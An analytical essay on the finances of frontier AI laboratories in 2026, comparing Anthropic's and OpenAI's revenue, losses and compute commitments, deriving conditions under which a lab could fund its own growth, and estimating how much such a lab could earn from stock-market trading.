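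Investors' response to the shares also depended on timing. CNA's *Anthropic's IPO bank closed position meant to stabilize stock* reports that the shares were down about 11% on 20 November, their second day of trading, during a wider fall in technology stocks. A company that expects to need outside money within a few years has good reason to raise it while investors are willing to provide it.

### OpenAI's losses

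OpenAI is in a much weaker position. According to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $10 billion, roughly 50% more than in the second. Its operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue.

A full set of accounts would probably show larger losses for OpenAI. The reported loss of $10.9 billion appears to be an adjusted figure, because it equals 109% of the $10 billion in revenue, and OpenAI told investors that its adjusted operating margin was −109%. The second-quarter figures match in the same way. If OpenAI adjusts its results as Anthropic does, the losses leave out the cost of shares given to staff. The like-for-like comparison would then be with Anthropic's adjusted profit of $2.5 billion, rather than the operating loss of $567 million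 used in press reports.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion |
| Growth on the second quarter | 47% | about 50% |
| Adjusted operating result | +$2.5 billion | −$10.9 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
| Source of the figures | unaudited accounts in a prospectus | unaudited documents for investors |

Revenue is also hard to compare. Anthropic counts sales through cloud companies in full, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site. This makes OpenAI's revenue look smaller but doesn't affect the loss, because a company that counts the partner's share as revenue must also count it as a cost.

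OpenAI has not published its quarterly spending on compute. If compute made up about 56% of its costs, as it did for Anthropic, OpenAI earned around $0.85 in revenue per dollar of compute in the third quarter. That would put it between Anthropic's results for 2025 and early 2026. One reason it trails Anthropic's early 2026 result is that it gives away much more. About 100 million people, or 8.5% of weekly users, pay for ChatGPT, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The rest use compute without paying, so OpenAI began showing advertisements in February to earn something from them. In August it said the advertising business was heading for $1 billion a year, which is small compared with its losses.

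The dollar gap between OpenAI's revenue and its costs has not yet narrowed. Between the second and third quarters, revenue rose by about $3.3 billion and costs by about $4.1 billion. The margin improved only because the loss grew by a smaller percentage than revenue.

Investors cover the difference. In November OpenAI raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* describes this as the first part of a round that could reach $20 billion. The $11 billion is about equal to one quarter's operating loss, and the whole round would cover less than two quarters of losses. OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing until 2027. In July it forecast that it would burn $278 billion in cash from 2026 to 2030, an average of about $56 billion a year, so it plans to depend on outside money for most of the decade.

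### A run rate that did not fit

In September, reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion, which would have made the company look much closer to funding itself. OpenAI later told investors that the figure was roughly $50 billion at the end of that month, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*. Dir.bg's *OpenAI губи над 10 млрд. долара за тримесечие въпреки рекордните приходи* says investors had also received the higher figure, a month before the lower one.

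The lower of the two figures is the plausible one, because it fits the quarterly revenue well. Ten billion dollars in a quarter is $40 billion a year. But revenue was growing by about 50% a quarter, so it was higher at the end of September than its average since July. If that growth was steady, the annual run rate on the last day of September was about $49 billion.

A run rate of $70 billion would mean that OpenAI earned $5.8 billion in September. That would leave $4.2 billion for July and August together, less than two months' revenue at the second-quarter average. Sales would have had to fall over the summer and then almost triple within weeks. More likely, the $70 billion is a measure of something else, such as the full price of sales through partners, so it is not a reliable basis for estimating how much compute OpenAI can buy.

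Anthropic's run rate passes the same test. Its third-quarter revenue annualizes to $68 billion, and it reported a run rate of $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion a month later. The run rate therefore grew 14% in October, which would amount to about 48% over a quarter, nearly the same as in the third quarter. Understanding AI raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is close to its limit. One month of growth is only slight evidence against that.

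### Who the customers are

Compute contracts last for years, so the income that pays for them has to last as well. About 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who pay for what they use and can stop on any day. The other 21% came from subscriptions.

So far customers have increased their spending. Sacra reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were, as a group, paying about nine times as much. This growth can end even if no customers leave, because it depends on them adding more work.

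Spending is also concentrated. More than 11,900 customers paid at least $100,000 each over the year to September and together provided 74% of revenue. About 40 million smaller customers provided the rest. The five largest customers, which Anthropic does not name, accounted for roughly 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none reached 10%. Their share fell to 21% in the third quarter, or about $3.6 billion.

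Some of Anthropic's customers compete with it or may do so later. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic began selling its own legal product. Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers who were breaking its terms. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* says these probably include other AI labs that train their models on Claude's answers. Anthropic would lose this revenue, up to $2.3 billion in nine months, if it fully enforced its terms.

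A start-up that pays for Claude with its investors' money is a weaker customer for a laboratory trying to fund itself. The laboratory books the payment as revenue and owes investors nothing for it, but the money is still outside investment that has passed through another company. If investors lost enthusiasm for AI, a laboratory with many such customers would lose sales and the chance to sell shares at the same time.

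There seems to be no published figure for how much of Anthropic's or OpenAI's revenue comes from investor-funded firms like these. The breakdown by customer size gives only a loose upper limit. Most of the 40 million small customers are presumably individuals and ordinary businesses, so the investor-funded share of Anthropic's revenue is unlikely to be above three-quarters and may be far lower.

Losing even a moderate share of revenue from investor-funded firms would matter, because most costs would stay. If a fifth of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue had come from such firms and had disappeared, Anthropic would have lost $3.4 billion in sales and saved perhaps $0.5 billion on serving those customers. Its operating loss for the quarter would have been about $3.5 billion instead of $0.6 billion, before any saving on partner fees.

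Long-term customer contracts would reduce the danger, but Anthropic's are small compared with what it has promised its suppliers. At the end of September, its customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases, less than it earns in a quarter. Its own commitments to suppliers are about $900 billion, roughly 65 times as much.

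## When a laboratory could pay for its own growth

Anthropic will have to pay for nearly all of its compute contracts with future sales, and simple algebra shows how large those sales must be.

### The self-funding condition

Let R be a laboratory's revenue in a year and C everything it pays for compute in that year, whether it rents, leases or buys. Let a be the share of revenue that goes on other cash costs, such as salaries, marketing and the fees that cloud companies keep. Those costs come to aR, which leaves (1 − a)R for compute, so the laboratory funds itself when

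C ≤ (1 − a)R

A laboratory can pay for its compute from revenue alone if R ÷ C is at least 1 ÷ (1 − a), where R is revenue, C is compute spending and a is the share of revenue that goes to other costs. If other costs take 30 cents of each dollar of revenue, the laboratory needs $1.43 of revenue for every dollar it spends on compute. When revenue is lower than that, the difference has to come from savings or investors.

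Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes *a*, the share of revenue spent on costs other than compute, but subtraction gives a fair estimate. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out share-based pay and donation charges, was about 15% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. Compute took 58% of revenue, so other costs took about 27%. The same method gives 33% for the second quarter and 35% for the first half of the year. OpenAI's plan for 2026 to 2030, which CNA summarises from the Financial Times, has revenue of $840 billion, compute spending of $856 billion and a cash burn of $278 billion. Revenue plus cash burn, minus compute, leaves $262 billion for everything else. That is 31% of revenue, and the share is higher if partners pay part of the compute bill directly. A value of 0.3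 is therefore reasonable for both companies.

By this test, Anthropic can just about pay for the compute it uses now, because it earned $1.72 for every dollar it spent on compute in the third quarter. OpenAI cannot, with estimated earnings of $0.85 per dollar. It would be harder for Anthropic to pay for the compute it has ordered but not yet received.

### A worked example

This example is a calculation, not a forecast. Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic's five largest contracts, with Broadcom, SpaceXAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. It spread the cost of each contract evenly over its term, except SpaceXAI's, which it counted at the full monthly rate. Anthropic's total commitments give a similar figure. According to the schedule EconoTimes took from the prospectus as amended on 10 November 2026,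 $451.6 billion of those commitments falls due by the end of 2030, or about $106 billion a year.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $67.8 billion. If a is 0.3, the company can spend 0.7 × 67.8 = $47.5 billion of that on compute. To pay $103 billion, it would need revenue of 103 ÷ 0.7, or about $147 billion, 2.2 times the third-quarter pace. If revenue stayed flat, Anthropic would be about $55.5 billion short every year.

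The next table gives the yearly revenue Anthropic would need for other values of a and C. The bills in the first and last rows come from the same November schedule.

| Yearly compute bill | a = 0.25 | a = 0.30 | a = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70.7 billion (contracts due in the year to September 2027) | $94 billion | $101 billion | $109 billion |
| $103 billion (the five largest contracts, fully delivered) | $137 billion | $147 billion | $158 billion |
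| $117 billion (yearly average of contracts due from October 2027 to 2030) | $156 billion | $167 billion | $180 billion |

All nine figures are above $81 billion, Anthropic's run rate at the end of October. The required revenue depends less on the exact value of *a* than on the size of the bill, since changing other costs by five percentage points changes the required revenue by only about 7%.

How soon Anthropic could pay for its own growth depends on how fast its revenue grows. The table below assumes that the whole $103 billion a year is due from the first day, that revenue starts at $67.8 billion and grows steadily, and that a stays at 0.3.

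| Growth in revenue | Time until revenue reaches $147 billion | Savings used by then |
|---|---|---|
| 47% a quarter, as in the third quarter | 6 months | $16 billion |
| 100% a year | 13 months | $35 billion |
| 50% a year | 23 months | $60 billion |
| 25% a year | 3½ years | $109 billion |
| 10% a year | 8 years | $254 billion |

Anthropic had about $250 billion after its share sale, so it could wait for revenue to catch up with these contracts as long as sales grew by a little more than 10% a year. Even without the sale, the $132 billion it already held would have lasted more than two years with no growth, and would not have run out if sales grew by 25% a year. Ortutay (2026) was more pessimistic in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, writing that the company would probably run through its cash quickly if it could not raise more soon.

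The comfortable result depends on Anthropic ordering no more compute. At third-quarter prices, $103 billion a year would buy about 2.6 times as much compute as it was using then, which leaves room for sales to grow. But if Anthropic signs new contracts as fast as its revenue rises, its compute costs will rise too, and the savings will have to last longer.

### Ordering on a forecast

The condition compares revenue and compute in the same year, but a laboratory orders the compute one or two years earlier. Dario Amodei explained the danger of ordering too much in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold each year and was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. At that rate of growth, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Amodei could therefore have ordered $1 trillion a year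 of compute starting at the end of 2027, a $5 trillion commitment over five years. If revenue then came to only $800 billion, he said, "no hedge on earth" could save the company.

The financial risk in Amodei's example is even greater than he suggested. With a at 0.3, compute costing $1 trillion needs revenue of $1.43 trillion, so the company would have been $300 billion short even if his forecast had been exactly right. With revenue of $800 billion, it would have been $440 billion short. If revenue had grown fivefold in 2027 instead of tenfold, the gap would have been $650 billion in a single year, more than five times what Anthropic raised in its record share sale. His conclusion that an error of a year could ruin the buyer holds up, though the order was hypothetical and he said the industry could not produce that much compute anyway.

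A general rule follows from the same reasoning. Suppose a laboratory orders compute L years ahead and expects revenue to multiply by f each year, but revenue actually multiplies by g. Compute then takes (f ÷ g)^L times the planned share of revenue. To pay its bills even in the slower case, the laboratory must plan to spend no more than this share of expected revenue on compute:

(1 − a) × (g ÷ f)^L

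The laboratory in the earlier example orders compute 18 months ahead and expects its revenue to triple each year, but revenue only doubles. It planned to spend 50% of revenue on compute, but with a at 0.3 the safe share is 0.7 × (2 ÷ 3)^1.5, or about 38%. At that share, it would break even if revenue doubled. If revenue tripled as expected, it would keep 32 cents of every dollar as profit, but it would have only a little over half the compute it could have afforded.

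This is why Amodei told Patel that a laboratory makes a profit when it has underestimated demand and a loss when it has overestimated it. A profit in this industry may reflect cautious ordering, so it is weaker evidence than usual that the business has matured. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, expects Anthropic to be profitable for another quarter or two and then return to losses, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

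Amodei's caution in ordering compute led to Anthropic's expensive short-term purchases in 2026, because revenue grew even faster than tenfold a year. Tenfold annual growth would have taken the company's run rate from $10 billion to about $68 billion by the end of October, but it reached $81 billion. Outside investment makes this kind of mistake less likely. A self-funded laboratory has to limit its orders to what it could pay for in a bad year, while one that can count on investors to cover a shortfall can order enough compute for a good year.

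### Holding research steady

Amodei also gave Patel a simplified model of a profitable laboratory. It spends $100 billion a year on compute, half to train new models and half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion. Amodei counted the remaining $50 billion as profit, but he left out staff, marketing and other costs. If these came to 30% of revenue, they would total $45 billion and reduce the surplus to $5 billion. The laboratory would need $1.43 in revenue per dollar of compute to break even, and it earns $1.50, so even a small overestimate of demand would lead to a loss.

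Anthropic can spend a larger share of its revenue on research compute because serving customers takes a smaller share. If serving takes a share s of revenue R, a laboratory can spend up to (1 − a − s)R on research compute. In Amodei's model s is one-third, which leaves about 37 cents of each dollar for research compute. At Anthropic s was 15% in the first half of 2026, which leaves 55 cents if a is 0.3. At the third-quarter revenue pace, that share would pay for $37 billion of research compute a year, about three times the annual rate at which Anthropic bought it in the first half.

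If Anthropic had kept its research at its early 2026 level, it could have funded itself by the autumn. Its contracts now prevent this, but it can end the largest flexible one, with SpaceXAI, by giving notice. That would cut its $103 billion annual bill by about $37 billion. Covering the remaining $66 billion would require revenue of $94 billion, which is 16% more than the October run rate. At the rate it was growing, Anthropic would reach that in less than two months.

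A laboratory that stopped training new models would soon lose the income. Models released in the previous six months earned more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, according to *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026). That number probably overstates how fast customers would leave, because many switch to the newest model just because it is available and would otherwise have kept using the old one. But Amodei agrees that a laboratory that only served its existing models would fall behind and lose demand, and Patel thinks its profits would last about two months.

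Keeping the research budget flat is less drastic. The laboratory still trains new models every year, and each one benefits from better algorithms and cheaper chips. It might keep most of its customers, depending on how far ahead its rivals can get by spending more.

### Keeping pace with rivals

Rivals are raising a lot of outside money. Besides Meta's planned share sale, SpaceX agreed to a $40 billion deal with Apollo to lease chips and servers, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic's landmark IPO* (2026). OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and expects to spend it all by 2028, CNA reports. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it competes for compute with companies that have "significantly greater financial resources than us", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

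Another of Amodei's examples helps show how fast a laboratory could grow without outside investment. A model costs $1 billion to train. The following year it brings in $4 billion in revenue and costs $1 billion to serve, for a profit of $2 billion over its life. But the laboratory is already spending $10 billion to train the next model, so the company loses money even though each model is profitable. If other costs take 30% of revenue, or $1.2 billion, the first model leaves $1.8 billion to train the next one. The laboratory can therefore raise its training budget by a factor of 1.8 a year from its own income. To raise it tenfold, it would need the other $8.2 billion from investors.

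Training budgets have tended to grow faster than that. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) derives that spending on training compute grew about 3.6 times a year between 2010 and 2022. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) assumes slower growth from now on, with training compute multiplying by 2.5 a year while its price falls by 25% a year. Spending would then multiply by about 1.9 a year, or by 2.25 if a chip shortage limited the annual price drop to 10%. A self-funded laboratory with Amodei's margins would almost keep up with spending growth of 1.9 times a year, but would slowly fall behind at 2.25.

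Those margins may be generous. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 did not earn back its research and development costs in the four months before a newer model replaced it, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *GPT-5 Margin*. Income from a model that does not cover its own costs cannot fund a more expensive successor. Sevilla and colleagues later raised their estimate of the cost of serving customers and lowered their estimate of marketing costs, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain.

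A self-funded laboratory could spend less on compute than its rivals and still have models nearly as good. With investors' money, OpenAI plans to spend $856 billion on compute over five years, on revenue of $840 billion. A self-funded laboratory with the same revenue and a at 0.3 could spend $588 billion, so by this rough calculation OpenAI would spend about 1.5 times as much. When Patel suggested that a laboratory should put more than half of its compute into research, Amodei replied that going from 50% to 70% would multiply research compute by only 1.4 and improve the model very little, because returns to compute are roughly logarithmic (each further improvement takes several times as much compute as the last). If he is right, OpenAI's extra compute would give it only a small advantage over a self-funded rival with equal revenue.

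This conclusion assumes equal revenue. A self-funded laboratory with half of OpenAI's planned revenue could afford $294 billion of compute, and OpenAI would outspend it almost three to one. Even a small advantage in quality could move customers from one laboratory to another, and a self-funded laboratory that lost customers would also have less compute for its next model. A laboratory that already sells as much as its rivals could probably do without investors, but a newcomer could not.

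*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* makes the strongest case that developers with smaller budgets can catch up. The paper compares two developers that each start by spending $1,000 on training. One multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year, while the other keeps spending $1,000. Both benefit from better hardware and algorithms. Using published formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its training compute, the paper finds that the big spender pulls ahead at first, but the gap later narrows because each yearly increase in its budget reduces the error by less than the one before.

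*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) compares the most advanced models with cheaper ones on two measures that are closer than prediction error to what customers buy. The first is a model's success rate on tasks that take a person four minutes, one hour or four hours. The second is its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. The gap in success rates at any given task length must eventually close because no model can exceed 100%, but the gap in time horizons can keep growing because they have no upper limit. A laboratory with a fixed budget would probably keep customers whose tasks are already routine and lose those who pay for the longest and hardest work. The second group seems more valuable at present, because Anthropic's growth comes largely from agents that work on long programming tasks.

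The argument so far takes rivals' spending as given, but rivals depend on investors too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies may cut their spending sharply if it fails to produce revenue, and that the fivefold yearly increase in training compute would then slow substantially. Every laboratory would then be limited to spending (1 − a)R, and the one with the most revenue would set the pace. Self-funding is therefore much harder for a laboratory that chooses it alone than for one whose rivals have also lost their investors.

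### The market for automated work

More capable AI could do more of the work that people are now paid for, which would raise R. Anthropic's prospectus estimates that knowledge work was worth more than $40 trillion worldwide in 2025. The $147 billion in the worked example is less than 0.4% of that. Amodei finds it hard to imagine that AI revenue will not reach trillions of dollars before 2030. OpenAI forecasts that its own revenue will rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. If a were still 0.3, the 2030 revenue would pay for $245 billion of compute, well above OpenAI's planned average of $171 billion a year. OpenAI could therefore be close to funding itself by the end of the decade if its forecast is right, though its compute bill in 2030 will presumably be above the average.

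The size of the market limits the industry as a whole more than the $40 trillion figure suggests. Amodei estimated that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of compute in 2026 and that the figure was roughly tripling each year, to about 100 gigawatts in 2028 and 300 in 2029. At his price of $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt a year, compute would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion in 2029. With a at 0.3, revenue would have to reach $4.3 trillion to $6.4 trillion, or 11% to 16% of what all knowledge work was worth in 2025. In his slow scenario, revenue is only in the "low hundreds of billions" in 2028. Even $300 billion of revenue would leave no more than $210 billion for compute that would cost at least $1 trillion that year. Investors would have to provide the rest, or construction would have to slow.

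Amodei expects growth in compute spending to slow. He thinks AI will raise economic growth to perhaps 10% or 20% a year, and compute spending cannot keep tripling in an economy growing at that rate. Once a new model costs about as much as the last one, the income from each model easily pays for the next. On this argument, the industry eventually funds itself because compute spending grows more slowly, even if revenue growth never speeds up.

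The wait could be long, since customers take time to change how they work. Amodei thinks highly capable AI might arrive in a year or two but is much less sure how soon the revenue would follow. He said one or two years, perhaps as many as five. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) points out that sales to businesses grow only as customers build models into their systems and redesign their work around them. It adds that AI companies increasingly pay for part of that work, which raises *a* just as *R* grows. But the paper also notes that demand may now exceed the available compute, in which case new data centres would bring new sales quickly. Anthropic's experience in 2026 supports that, at least for programming.

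*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI creates economic value, laboratories capture part of it, and they spend that income on more compute, data and researchers. The paper treats the share that laboratories capture as a separate unknown. It also notes that laboratories still fund most of their spending with money raised on investors' expectations, and much less with current revenue. Anthropic's 2026 accounts are an exception, but OpenAI's fit this description well.

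### Falling prices

A laboratory captures less of the value when rivals offer something similar for less. Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls by a median factor of 50 a year, ranging from 9 to 900 depending on the task. At that median rate, a laboratory that sold the same model for a year would need 50 times as much usage to earn the same revenue. In practice, laboratories avoid this by releasing better models at similar prices, which is another reason they cannot stop training.

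Lower prices for the best models would do more damage. If Anthropic had to halve its prices while its costs per answer stayed the same, it would need to serve twice as many requests to earn the same revenue. Serving customers took at most 27% of its compute in the first half of 2026, so it would then take up to 54%. Anthropic could still pay its bills, but it would do less research, because the share of compute left for research and everything else would fall from about 73% to 46%.

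AI prices are already under some pressure. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that OpenAI cut the prices of its cheaper models and told investors that usage had risen and more cuts were possible. Higher usage doesn't prove that revenue rose, because a company that halves its price needs twice the usage to earn the same revenue. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reports that Meta and Microsoft, which had spent billions of dollars on Anthropic's technology, were pushing their staff to use tools developed in-house. Other companies had begun to limit what their engineers could spend on AI. Grandhi adds that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are narrowing the gap with the leading closed ones.

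Amodei expects competition to leave laboratories with healthy margins. He sees room for only three or four firms, as in cloud computing, because entry costs so much, and he notes that their models differ. He compares the result to a Cournot equilibrium, an economic model in which a few firms each decide how much to produce and prices stay above cost. Patel objected that the industry already had three leading firms, which were not making a profit. Amodei replied that each firm earns good margins on serving customers and loses money only because it is still scaling up its training.

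The self-funding condition is hard to meet in the textbook version of Cournot's model. With n identical firms, the margin on each sale is 1 ÷ (n × e), where e is the percentage by which usage rises when the price falls by 1%. With three firms and an e of 1, the margin is 33%. If other costs still take 30 cents of each dollar, 3 cents are left for research. If e is 2, the margin halves to 17%, and the laboratory makes a loss before paying for any training. Amodei described the margins as "not zero", but they have to be well above a for a laboratory to fund its own growth.

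Real margins are far higher than in this simple model. Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar after serving costs in the first half of 2026, because its product differed from its rivals' and compute was scarce. Open-weight models may also stop improving so quickly. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* notes that developers might stop releasing such models, especially once they have nearly caught up with the leaders and have more to gain from selling access. Margins could thus fall a long way before Anthropic could no longer pay for research. If *a* is 0.3, spending 36 cents of each dollar of revenue on research compute, as in the first half of 2026, requires a margin of 66%.

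### Cheaper algorithms and automated research

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result. Tom's Hardware reports that, according to Anthropic, Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through lower prices and greater efficiency. But a customer would then have to run two-thirds more tasks for Anthropic to earn as much as before. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) likewise argues that costs per unit will keep falling across the industry, but customers' total spending has to rise for laboratories to become profitable.

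AI that does research itself would change both sides of the condition. The smaller effect is on staff costs. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. But partner fees and marketing took 19% of revenue in the first half of the year, so even a laboratory with no staff costs could hardly bring *a* below 0.2. In the worked example, an *a* of 0.2 would lower the required revenue from $147 billion to $129 billion.

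The larger effect is on how much compute a laboratory needs to stay competitive. Economists define effective compute as the compute used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a laboratory must raise its effective compute tenfold each year to keep up, and algorithms become three times as efficient, it needs 3.3 times as much actual compute. If automated research makes them five times as efficient, it needs only twice as much. With chip prices falling 25% a year, as mentioned above, its spending would have to grow only about 1.5 times, which is within the limit of 1.8 that Amodei's margins allow.

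That helps a self-funded laboratory only if it can get the better algorithms. Patel observed that few technologies spread as fast as new AI methods. If that continues, a laboratory with less compute can use ideas that richer rivals paid to discover. But if AI systems make most of the discoveries inside the company that runs them, the ideas may stay there, and whoever has the most compute for research will also have the best algorithms. The tenfold target in the example would then rise too.

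Anthropic appears to be planning for the second possibility. After reading the whole prospectus, thezvi concludes that its business plan centers on "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A company that believes this has a strong reason to take investors' money even when its revenue could cover its current spending. Amodei said the returns to research spending are already diminishing at $50 billion a year. Patel answered that the returns on an additional genius, even if diminishing, could still be quite high.

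## Income from financial trading

If a laboratory's AI could predict prices better than other traders, the laboratory could earn money on its first day of trading, without waiting for customers to change the way they work. The Omegas in Tegmark's story rejected the stock market, but a real laboratory might not. Its income would depend on how much money other traders could lose and how far its own orders moved prices against it.

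### What the best traders earn

Jane Street, Citadel Securities and Hudson River Trading are among the most profitable electronic trading firms. All three are market makers, which means they offer to buy and sell the same securities all day and earn the small difference between the two prices. Jane Street and Hudson River also trade on their own predictions, as hedge funds do. The table shows net trading revenue before staff pay and other costs.

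| Firm | 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | $39.6 billion | over $40 billion by the end of July |
| Citadel Securities | $12.2 billion | over $15 billion by the end of September |
| Hudson River Trading | about $12 billion | over $21 billion by the end of September |

Jane Street's figures come from Bloomberg's *Jane Street Lost $15 Billion in Its First Down Month* (2026). Those for Citadel Securities come from The Business Times' *Citadel Securities nets record US$12 billion trading haul* (2026) and 星島日報's *城堡證券淨交易收入 前三季超過150億元* (2026). Hudson River's 2025 figure of about $12 billion is an estimate. It is based on Davies's *Morning Coffee* (2026), which links to a report that the firm's revenue had passed $21 billion and gives the increase as 74%, which makes sense only as a comparison with the whole of 2025. The estimate is consistent with DAS INVESTMENT's *Citadel Securities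 verdient 4,3 Milliarden Dollar in drei Monaten* (2026), which reports that Hudson River's $6.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026 was more than half of its 2025 total.

The three firms together took in about $64 billion in 2025, less than the $70.7 billion that Anthropic's compute contracts require in the year to September 2027. Their 2026 revenue is already above $76 billion. If a laboratory were to take over all their business, that revenue could therefore cover Anthropic's bill, but not the average of $171 billion a year that OpenAI plans to spend.

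Trading firms' profits are well below their revenue. Citadel Securities made a profit of about $5.4 billion on revenue of $12.2 billion in 2025. Jane Street kept a larger share in the first quarter of 2026, with a profit of $10.3 billion on revenue of $16.1 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Jane Street Still on Record Pace After $15 Billion July Loss* (2026). An AI laboratory with few human traders might keep more because it would spend less on pay, which cost Citadel Securities $3.5 billion in the first eleven months of 2025.

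A newcomer would need more than better predictions to win this business. Davies attributes the record year to "the right kind of volatility", in which prices swung up and down without going far in either direction, so market makers kept buying in the dips and selling in the rallies. Quant funds, which use mathematical models to predict prices, had a very bad year in the same markets. Market makers also depend on a steady flow of other people's orders. Citadel Securities handles more than a third of share trades by American retail investors, and a newcomer would have to persuade brokers to send it those orders instead.

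Jane Street's total also includes gains on long-term investments, such as its stakes in Anthropic and the AI cloud company CoreWeave. Part of the largest figure in the table therefore depends on investors putting money into AI, and trading income is supposed to replace that money.

Hedge funds earn more from prediction. LCH Investments, which invests in hedge funds, estimated that the 20 most successful managers made about $94 billion for their clients in 2024. But those managers invested hundreds of billions of dollars of other people's money, often in shares held for months or years. A laboratory would need a similar amount of capital to make such profits.

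### The fund that stopped growing

The best trading record belongs to the Medallion fund of Renaissance Technologies, an American firm built by mathematicians and computer scientists. Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) puts the fund's average return from 1988 to 2018 at 66% a year before fees, and its total trading profits at more than $100 billion.

At 66% a year, $10 billion would grow to about $1.6 trillion in ten years. Renaissance instead limited Medallion to around $10 billion because its researchers had concluded that a larger fund would move prices too much and earn a lower return on every dollar. The firm bought out the last outside investors in the early 2000s, and it pays profits out to the remaining owners, mostly current and former employees, rather than reinvesting them.

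A return of 66% on $10 billion is $6.6 billion a year, less than a tenth of what Anthropic owes for compute over the next year. Renaissance also runs larger funds for outsiders, which hold their positions for longer and have performed much worse. In 2020 Medallion reportedly gained 76% while the largest of the other funds lost about a fifth. Renaissance has not managed to make its best methods work with more money in three decades, though it has the same incentive to do so as a laboratory would.

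### How orders move prices

A trader who wants to buy a large number of shares has to split the order into many small ones. As the trader buys, the price rises, and the later shares cost more. Researchers have measured this price impact in shares, futures, options and Bitcoin, and the results fit a simple formula called the square-root law:

cost per dollar traded ≈ Yσ√(Q ÷ V)

Here Q is the size of the whole order, V is the total value of the security's trading in a day, and σ is its daily volatility, the size of a typical day's price move. Y is a constant close to 1. Yuki Sato and Kiyoshi Kanazawa tested the law on eight years of orders from the Tokyo Stock Exchange and found an exponent very close to one half for practically every share.

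Suppose a share moves by 2% on a typical day. An order worth 1% of the day's trading then costs about 2% × √0.01, or 0.2% of its value. An order four times as large costs 0.4% of its value, so the total cost in dollars is eight times as high.

A trader's edge, α, is the gain per dollar that the trader expects before price impact. The profit on an order is the edge minus the impact, multiplied by the size of the order:

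profit = αQ − YσQ√(Q ÷ V)

The first term grows in proportion to Q, and the second grows faster. At some size an extra dollar adds as much cost as gain, and the trader should stop there. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best order and its profit:

best order = V × (2α ÷ 3Yσ)²

profit = α × (best order) ÷ 3

At the most profitable trade size, the trader loses two-thirds of the edge to price impact and keeps the rest. The profit is (4 ÷ 27) × α³V ÷ (Yσ)². It rises with the cube of the edge, so doubling the edge multiplies profit by eight.

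### A very good system in the American stock market

The calculation for a laboratory assumes that the daily value of trading in American shares, V, is $800 billion, a round number near the 2025 level. Profit is proportional to V, so an error in V changes the profit by the same percentage. The calculation also assumes that σ is 2%, Y is 1 and the edge is 0.5%, and that the system spreads its orders over all shares in proportion to their trading.

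The most profitable order is then $800 billion × (0.01 ÷ 0.06)² = $22.2 billion a day, or one thirty-sixth of the market. It earns a profit of 0.5% × $22.2 billion ÷ 3 = $37 million a day, or about $9.3 billion over a year of 252 trading days.

| Edge | Share of the market's trading | Orders per day | Profit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.7% | $5.6 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 0.5% | 2.8% | $22 billion | $9.3 billion |
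| 1% | 11% | $89 billion | $75 billion |

An edge of 1% would cover Anthropic's $70.7 billion, so the formula doesn't rule out a laboratory paying for its compute by trading, but the system would have to be very accurate. If a typical daily move is 2%, an average gain of 0.5% requires predicting the direction correctly about 60% of the time, for every share and every day. An edge of 1% requires about 69%. Zuckerman quotes Robert Mercer, a former head of Renaissance, as saying the firm was right on 50.75% of its trades. The comparison is loose because Medallion makes a very large number of trades over different lengths of time, but even an edge of 0.5% is a generous assumption.

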